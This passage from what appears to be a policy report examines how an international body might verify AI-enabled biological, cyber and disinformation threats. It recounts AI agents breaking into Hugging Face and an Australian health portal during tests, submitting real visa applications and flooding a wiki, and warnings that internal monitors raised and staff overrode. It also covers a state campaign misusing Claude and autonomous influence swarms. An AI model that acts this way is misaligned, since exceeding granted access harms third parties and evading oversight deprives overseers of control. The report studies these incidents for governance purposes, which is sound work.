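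Officials gave more detail in Geneva on 15 December, at a lunchtime event alongside the parties' annual meeting. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists three questions for the panel, starting with "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, spot and investigate outbreaks, and screen DNA orders. At the end he said that verification needed new thinking, but he did not connect it to AI. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided a question from someone at a non-governmental organisation about how to make sure that such a system worked. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiations.

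DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, and most would help governments that want to comply, but they are some way from a system that could detect whether a government is lying. Washington may also have few people available to design such a system. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House once had about 30 biosecurity specialists and now relies on a handful of people, one of them part-time.

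Other governments said little in public, and most of the reaction came from researchers. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opportunity. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed the chance to make progress. Their argument is partly persuasive because the United States had blocked verification for most of the previous 25 years. But the opportunity is much less useful if the US government cannot say what it wants.

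### Where the negotiations stand

The working group's draft report would set up another group, open to all parties, to work on compliance and verification from 2027. Nobody seriously disputes this step, but the parties disagree about what the new group may discuss. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful uses. The parties also disagree on whether every verification measure must be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

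CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft's text, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. They had settled nearly all of the passage on what the verification talks might cover. The remaining disagreements could still block the draft, because the group decides by consensus and no part binds anyone until the parties accept the whole. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over export controls, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

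The last five days of negotiation are scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. If the December session succeeds, the parties will have a forum to discuss verification, but any inspectors would still be years away.

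### What an AI system could look at

An AI system without inspectors would have to rely mostly on information that already exists. Six kinds might help.

| Signal | Who holds the data | Suspicious pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building declarations | The convention's support unit and the parties; the public sees only some | A known laboratory is missing | A busy official made a mistake |
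| Publications and patents | Publishers and patent offices | An active research group suddenly stops publishing | Its funding ended, or a company wants secrecy |
| Procurement | Suppliers, customs services, the buyer's government | A sharp rise in purchases for work on very infectious organisms | A new vaccine plant |
| DNA synthesis orders | The companies that make the DNA | A dangerous order from a customer with no evident need for it | Research on vaccines or diagnostic tests |
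| Disease surveillance | Hospitals, health ministries, the World Health Organization | A disease in an unusual place or season, or near a closed laboratory | Travel, a natural outbreak, an accident in lawful research |
| Environmental samples | Whoever can enter the site | Traces of an organism that the site did not declare | The organism lives in the local soil |

Confidence-building declarations are annual reports in which states describe their laboratories and biodefence programmes. By December 2025, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had submitted 117 for that year, the sixth record in a row (CBW Events, 2025). The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that their quality varies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count in which 74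 of 113 states had restricted public access to theirs. That leaves 39 public reports, from about a fifth of the convention's parties. Software that could read only the public reports would mostly examine the states with the least to hide.

A sudden drop in publications on a subject can be a sign of secret weapons work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. AI could watch for such gaps across thousands of research groups and in many languages. But a gap at one laboratory is weaker evidence than Flyorov had, because single laboratories often stop publishing, while he saw nearly all the leading researchers in a famous field stop at once.

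Tracking procurement has the best record of detecting biological weapons work. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but they could have used only a small fraction of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted to having had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors could pursue the discrepancy because Iraq had just lost a war and had to let them in. An AI system might find a similar discrepancy in trade records today, but it would not give inspectors the power to demand invoices.

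Disease surveillance works only after people or animals have fallen ill, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak shows how long a government can defend a false explanation. Environmental samples could be much stronger evidence, but inspectors have to get into the building to take them. Biological traces are also weaker evidence than the uranium particles that inspectors found in Syria, which were plainly human-made and still there years later. Staff can clean a biology laboratory quickly, and many dangerous organisms also live in nature.

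Combining the signals adds limited evidence because several can have the same harmless cause. For example, a government building a vaccine institute might buy equipment, order DNA and hire scientists, who stop publishing while they work on something confidential. Software would report several alarms at once, but they would not be independent checks.

The Georgetown article argues that AI should therefore only produce leads. Human analysts would review them, and the state concerned could then reply in writing. If questions remained, the parties could use the consultations the convention already provides for. The next step is a complaint to the UN Security Council. Russia tried this in 2022, with accusations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its call for an investigation. Russia or any other permanent member would veto a complaint against itself.

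The article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot using declarations and public data. Its organisers would measure whether declarations became more complete, how many queries the software led to, how many states took part, and what they thought of it. These measures would not show whether the software had flagged the right activities. To test that, the organisers could hide invented weapons programmes among the real data and count how many the software found and how many innocent laboratories it flagged. They could also try it on old trade records from Iraq, where the answer is known. Until somebody publishes such figures, there is little reason to believe the system is one "everyone can trust". It also matters who runs it, because few rivals of the United States would accept warnings from an American company's model.

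### Screening orders for DNA

Many biology projects begin with an order for custom-made DNA, so the companies that make it can stop some dangerous work before it starts. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order, and the company may ask the customer for an explanation or refuse to fill the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily follow a common screening procedure.

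AI could help by estimating what an unfamiliar sequence does instead of only matching it against a list. The Georgetown article mentions earlier government research in which software did this with "useful accuracy". The body would need actual error rates, because even a small share of false alarms would delay a lot of medical research.

In the United States, a 2024 framework required screening of synthetic DNA orders only when they were bought with federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered its revision. In 2026 the government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Experts gave the policy "tempered praise", according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's biosecurity news roundup, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

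Governments designed screening to stop individuals and small groups, not other governments. But if states agreed to a common screening standard, the body could check whether they followed it. Inspectors could read each country's law, examine companies' records and place harmless test orders to see whether the companies noticed them. This would be ordinary auditing of declared businesses, and screening is probably the part of biological security that the body could verify best.

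### Finding out whether a programme used AI

Even if AI can help inspectors, they seem unlikely to be able to tell whether a weapons programme had used it. If scientists used a commercial chatbot, its developer might have a record of their conversations, but would have to recognise them as weapons work and be willing to report them. If a state ran its own copy of a model, no one else would have such a record.

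The organism itself might show that AI was used. Radical Numerics, a start-up, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. Even if it can, it would miss cases in which AI only planned the work or diagnosed failures, because that help need not leave a mark on the organism.

Intelligence agencies may learn more, but other governments cannot check their claims without seeing the intelligence behind them. In April 2025 the State Department reported that China's military was using AI in biological research with potential military applications, according to The Washington Times (2025). The reported use would not by itself be a breach, since using AI in biology is legal and common.

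Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an agreement to control the use of AI in making biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". This is probably right as far as verification goes. But the body could manage without such an agreement, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons however a state makes them. Inspectors who found one would not need to prove that AI had helped to make it.

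AI matters more for whether anyone finds the programme at all. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, two of whom defected and described it in detail. If AI let a much smaller team do the same work, there would be fewer potential defectors and fewer unusual purchases. The laboratory trial with novices provides little evidence of how much labour AI saves a team of experts, so nobody knows how far AI has reduced the number of people needed. The body would do better to investigate that than to look for traces of AI in a particular programme, because the answer affects how much it can infer from finding no sign of a programme.

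### After an outbreak

If prevention fails, investigators have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and then who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence, since a government that expects others to trace an attack back to it has a reason not to attempt one.

The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but this power does not cover secret development. The International Science Council (2025) has proposed a fuller framework for suspected breaches, with agreed events that would trigger an investigation. Without agreed triggers, governments would argue about whether to investigate while the evidence disappeared.

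AI may help trace engineered organisms. In the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public competition that ran in 2020, entrants used software to identify which of more than a thousand laboratories had designed a piece of DNA. The best entries included the right laboratory among their top ten guesses about 95% of the time. However, the software had learned from earlier designs by those laboratories, and a secret weapons laboratory would not have shared any. Ten candidates are too many to support an accusation, but the list would give investigators a place to start.

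The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has warned that AI could design biological agents that existing attribution methods could not trace. It also thinks the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack, although its methods have improved since 2001.

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI could search any laboratory in the country and question its staff, and it had the bacteria from the letters. It still took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, an army scientist who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the bacteria had come from. An international team would face the same scientific problem in a foreign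 country, with only the access that the country's government allowed.

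## Detecting cyberattacks carried out by AI

The body would have almost nothing to inspect before a cyberattack, but it could often work out afterwards what had happened. Much of the evidence is outside the attacker's country, on the victim's computers and in the records of companies whose services the attacker used, so the body would need less cooperation from that country than investigators of a disease outbreak need from the country where it began.

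### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

Inspectors can count missiles because they are large, manufactured objects. A cyber weapon consists mostly of an exploit and knowledge of the flaw it uses. It fits on a memory stick, and a thousand copies are no more dangerous than one. Security firms also legally use the same kinds of tools to test their clients' defences.

A state that showed its exploits to inspectors would also risk losing them all, because an exploit stops working once users have repaired the flaw it relies on. The inspectors' home governments might copy the exploits too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits taken from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, hackers whom the US and British governments linked to North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England.

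AI makes counting exploits even less useful, because a state with a capable model doesn't need to stockpile them. It could have the model write exploits on demand, and use the same model to repair its own software the rest of the time.

### Three sets of records

If an attacker uses a commercial AI model to break into a foreign hospital, the hospital's computers may log which accounts the attacker used and which files were opened. Network operators, including internet providers and companies that rent out servers, can see which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but encryption usually hides the content. The AI provider can see the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and the account that paid for them. Most of these organisations are private, and none has to give its records to an international body.

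An AI provider may be the only one to see that several attacks are connected. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude model. It concluded in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Each target could see at most the attack on itself. But security researchers complained that Anthropic published no technical traces, such as server addresses, so outsiders could not check its conclusion. Providers now hold a lot of this information. A public catalogue of threat reports lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

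If the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody else sees the instructions it gives the model. The victim and the network operators still have their records, but these may not show which model the attacker used, or whether it used one at all. If the attacker rents the model, the company hosting it could keep a record of the requests. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that requested its commands from an open-weight model on a commercial host, and Google described the same malware that November.

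As with biological weapons, the body would not usually need to prove that AI was involved. But losing the AI provider's records matters more here, because they may be the quickest way to find the attacker.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 while trying to solve a test. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and told the police, but could not say which model was responsible or whether a company hosted it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

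The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover unusual activity in its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records. On 20 July the companies compared their findings and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

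OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because its monitoring repeatedly detected the problem but people misjudged the warnings. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, and they let the test continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI shut that server down and made repairs, but resumed the tests two days later.

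The Medicare case took much longer. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach on 15 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September, 92 days after it happened.

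OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts.

| Case | Who noticed | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When the victim, government or public learned |
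|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | Anthropic | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Victims and authorities: over about ten days; public: about eight weeks after detection |
| Hugging Face | The victim | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, a week after the attack ended | Victim told of OpenAI's role the same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | Agency: 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 after OpenAI knew |
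| German wiki | Outside researchers, in public | Spring 2026 | Reportedly weeks before it became public | Public: 4 September, some months later |
| US visa forms | Anthropic | May and August 2026 | By October | Public: October, up to about five months later |

In the wiki case, agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. In the visa case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real State Department site. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) notes that the department processed none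 of them and that Anthropic reported the incident itself.

Other companies were also slow to disclose incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

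Most of these cases were accidents at companies that eventually admitted them. A state that attacked with its own model would have no reason to report itself, so the attack would become known only if the victim or an intelligence agency detected it. A deliberate attack could probably stay hidden for longer than the delays above suggest.

### From a computer to a government

Investigators usually start with the machine that contacted the victim. It often belongs to another of the attacker's victims or to a company that rents out servers, so investigators have to follow the connections back through several networks. They also compare the attacker's code, servers, targets and working hours with those of earlier attacks. These comparisons may link the attack to a known group. A mistake, such as reusing a personal email address, may then identify a member. Finally, investigators have to show that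 a government directed the group, which the technical evidence rarely proves by itself.

Attackers can forge some of these clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had planted one of these clues. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. AI may make it harder to compare new attacks with earlier ones, because a model can write new code for each victim and work at any hour.

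Even a correct attribution may not establish intent, which is the most important question. The matching records tied the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's computers, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether anyone had ordered it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) suggests that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That company would have struggled to convince Washington that an escaped test was to blame without letting outsiders examine its logs.

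Governments prefer to attribute cyberattacks themselves, partly because the decisive evidence often comes from their own spying. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures less than four weeks after it became known. Many private experts doubted the published evidence. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks before the attack, which would explain both the FBI's confidence and its reluctance to say more. An accusation also creates pressure to respond, so governments want to choose whether and when to make one.

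Microsoft proposed an independent organisation to attribute cyberattacks in 2016 and later compared it to the IAEA. *Stateless Attribution*, published by the research institute RAND in 2017, proposed a version made up of technical experts from companies and universities, with no government representatives. Supporters of the idea argue that private firms already do much of the attribution work, and that a joint finding with published evidence would persuade more people than one government's claim.

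The main objection is that such an organisation would lack intelligence agencies' secrets and the power to demand companies' logs. Victims may also fear lawsuits or embarrassment if they share records, and attackers could learn from published evidence how to avoid being caught. An accused state would probably reject the finding. Syria and Russia rejected the findings of the team that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team still gave other governments a detailed public case that did not rest on one country's intelligence.

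The body could avoid part of the problem by establishing only that an attack came from certain computers and that a named organisation controlled them, leaving governments to decide whether a state was responsible. Such findings would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where both companies had good records, but much less useful against a state that used hacked machines in several countries and refused to answer questions.

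### What the UN process can do

In July 2025 governments agreed to replace the UN's temporary working groups on information security with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. States can use it to discuss threats, arrange training and develop the eleven voluntary norms that a group of experts agreed in a 2015 report. Under one norm, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure. Under another part of the report, they should substantiate accusations against each other. The UN also keeps a directory of national contacts that governments can call during an incident.

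The Global Mechanism cannot investigate an attack, rule on who was responsible or make a company hand over its records. It decides by consensus, so an accused state could block any attempt to give it these powers. The United States and China have separately agreed on a channel for AI incidents. These arrangements can help a government ask a question quickly, but they don't oblige anyone to answer truthfully.

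### What a duty to report would need

A reporting duty would do little about a state that attacks with its own model. It could reveal accidents and the misuse of commercial models if the law defines an incident broadly enough.

The high threshold in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, leaves gaps. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A loss of control over a model is also reportable if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare cases, so neither would meet that test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the European Union's law did cover the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future ones. The Next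 Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki takeover does not clearly fit the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm.

A better reporting threshold for the body would be any unauthorised access by an AI system to another organisation's computers, whether or not it did harm. This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, though perhaps not a wiki that anyone may edit. The number of reports looks manageable, since OpenAI had notified just over 100 organisations worldwide by the time of the Australian hearing.

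New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If OpenAI first knew about the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay from 83 days to 57. The remaining 57 days are mostly the time OpenAI took to find the breach. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to look for incidents. Searching can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records.

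The report must also reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat in a public inbox, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. In the United States, a White House task force has put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. The body would see those reports only if the US government passed them on, and other governments might hesitate to send theirs to a foreign defence department. It would be better for companies to notify the victim, their own government and the body at the same time, through contacts on duty day and night.

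Without preserved logs, the body would have only the company's account. Companies and victims routinely delete old records, and some business customers pay AI providers to keep none. OpenAI sent an email about one breach 83 days after it happened, so a victim that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have checked the claim. The law could require a provider to preserve everything connected with a suspected incident and immediately send the body a hash of it, as in Altmann's scheme for drone attacks. Investigators would also need to be the ones who choose which logs to examine. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the earlier warnings.

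Employees may know about an incident long before their company reports it. Fortune reported that unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks but executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Its new voluntary reporting system lets any employee propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. California and Illinois protect employees who raise certain safety concerns. An employee who contacted an international body would also need protection from prosecution for revealing secrets, and only their own government could grant it.

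Companies that report incidents also need some protection, because a report may be evidence of a crime. Schneier asks why American prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the law against computer hacking. Aviation offers a possible compromise. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA, but this does not protect them if they committed a crime. A similar rule could spare AI companies from penalties when they report an accident within the deadline, while leaving them liable for deliberate attacks and incidents they concealed.

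## What counts as large-scale disinformation and who may judge it

Governments disagree about which stories count as disinformation, whereas they agree that breaking into a hospital's computers is an attack. Some disinformation campaigns contain almost no false statements. Before the body could investigate a campaign, its members would have to agree on what they were forbidding and whether an outsider may judge it.

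### Overlapping terms

In WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025), Daniel Trielli, who studies media at the University of Maryland, distinguishes disinformation from misinformation by intent. Both are false, but only disinformation is spread to deceive. The same post can therefore be disinformation when its inventor publishes it and misinformation when a voter passes it on. An investigator who sees only the post can't tell which it is.

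Propaganda is organised communication meant to win people over to a cause or a government. It need not be false or secret. A wartime poster with an appeal to save fuel, for example, is propaganda.

The European Union prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines it as intentional, coordinated and manipulative behaviour that could harm a society's values, procedures or political processes (EEAS, 2026). The behaviour need not include a false statement. The EEAS also calls it "mostly non-illegal", which poses a problem for a body meant to verify whether states keep their legal obligations.

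Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Facebook's owner, Meta, uses a narrower definition in which fake accounts must be central to the operation (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*). Neither definition depends on whether the posts are true. Researchers can often only measure coordinated behaviour of any kind, because platform data can show that accounts act alike but rarely whether their owners are who they claim to be.

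### Four hard cases

In 2016, according to a US indictment, Russian military intelligence officers published stolen Democratic Party emails while posing as a lone Romanian hacker. The emails were largely genuine, but the officers deceived readers about who was publishing them and why. This report counts that as a disinformation campaign because its definition is broader than the usual one and covers false identities as well as false content.

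Suppose ten thousand people sincerely believe a false rumour about a vaccine and agree to post it at noon. They are spreading misinformation without hiding anything, but in the data they may still look like a network of fake accounts. Di Marco and colleagues note that viral trends and memes can produce similar patterns without any planning.

A state broadcaster that lies under its own name is open about its identity but still deceives people. Government agencies do this too. The EEAS reports that in 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service issued official statements falsely alleging EU and NATO plots to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia.

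Governments also deceive their own citizens. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how accounts linked to the Ugandan government engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour during the 2021 election. Facebook suspended the accounts, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook. A report on Rwanda found a pro-government network on X that used AI.

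| Case | Disinformation in the usual sense | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | FIMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agents publish genuine emails through fake personas | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens sincerely post a false rumour together | No, misinformation | No | No |
| A state broadcaster lies to foreigners under its own name | Yes | No | Yes, if organised |
| A government lies to its own citizens through fake accounts | Yes | Yes | No |

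Of these definitions, only the broad one used here covers all three cases of deliberate deception. Its drawback is that someone must judge both what is true and who is speaking.

### Four campaigns that used AI

The best evidence on recent campaigns comes from AI companies, which can see what operators asked their models to do, and from researchers who track the resulting posts.

| Campaign | Operator | Scale | Languages | Measured reach |
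|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Sanae Takaichi, from October 2025 | A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | Part of a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts | Japanese, Chinese, English | At most 4 views per video found, 108 for the most-viewed meme |
| Rybar network, reported February 2026 | A Russian media network | Posts on X, Telegram and websites | Russian, English, Spanish | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
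| International Burke Institute, reported August 2026 | Users in Russia | A fake institute, promoted on five platforms | Mostly English, some German | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most Telegram channels |
| Fake videos of a US Senate candidate, October 2026 | Storm-1516, a Russian operation | One new account, 15 bots and three large accounts | English, for American voters | About 857,000 views in 24 hours for one video |

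The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user's other reports, the operators ran Chinese AI models on their own computers and used more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and false complaints about dissidents' accounts. OpenAI probably found only some of the posts. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

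The Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The copied scholarship lent respectability to the site, which also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators.

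Storm-1516 reached a far larger audience with far fewer resources. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a month-old account with few followers posted two videos, probably made with AI, and 15 bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the three had previously advertised for paid partnerships. X suspended two of the accounts by late the next day, after hundreds of thousands of views.

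The Rybar case is close to an experiment. One of Rybar's users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. The tweets were of much the same kind, so the difference in views was probably due to the size of each account's existing audience.

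### What "large-scale" should mean

The Takaichi campaign was part of a huge programme but reached almost nobody, while the Storm-1516 video needed about 20 accounts. Defining "large-scale" by effort would include the campaign but might miss the video, and defining it by reach would do the opposite.

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and tracks how far content spreads beyond the communities where it started. The scale is useful for comparing campaigns, but it doesn't measure audience size. Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, ranks slightly below a pro-Russian campaign in Africa whose biggest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. The African campaign ranks higher because news websites published articles by its invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin".

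A treaty rule would work better if it were based on effort rather than reach, because states should be able to tell whether they are breaking it. A government knows how many people it employs to run fake accounts, but it can't know in advance whether a post will spread. The body could still use reach to decide which cases to investigate first.

### AI swarms

An AI swarm would need few staff, which makes effort harder to measure. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The evidence for each differs:

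| Property | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Keeps lasting identities and memory | Real campaigns have used lasting fake personas, but public reports do not show that AI agents remembered earlier exchanges |
| Pursues a shared aim while varying tone and content | Seen in real campaigns, though humans often directed the variation |
| Adapts in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies | Bots have replied to people, but only simulations show agents changing tactics according to what works |
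| Operates with minimal human oversight | Reported in 2026 |
| Can work across platforms | Reported in 2026 |

In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), one of the swarm paper's co-authors recalls an early case from 2023, called fox8, in which researchers found more than a thousand AI-driven bots promoting cryptocurrency scams on Twitter. The bots held realistic conversations with each other and with people, and bot-detection software could not distinguish them from human users. The researchers found them because some had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals, which a more careful operator would have filtered out.

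The closest thing yet to a political swarm came to light in September 2026. In the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report that Iran, China and groups in Israel each used AI agents to run influence campaigns with minimal human involvement. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. The reporters rely on security researchers and unnamed US officials, and they describe the campaigns as crude.

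In *Automated Disinformation*, which appeared a few weeks later, Schroeder and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. These findings are compatible, because agents can open accounts and post by themselves without learning from the public's reaction. Schroeder and colleagues expect the more immediate danger to come from mixed teams, in which AI writes and translates while people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a good swarm would be hard to detect and so nobody knows how many already exist, as Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* notes.

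### What AI can do in a conversation

AI is very persuasive when people agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

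The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving false information. This helps anyone who wants to deceive, because a liar can produce claims faster than someone who has to check them.

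In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser increased it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

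### What real campaigns have achieved

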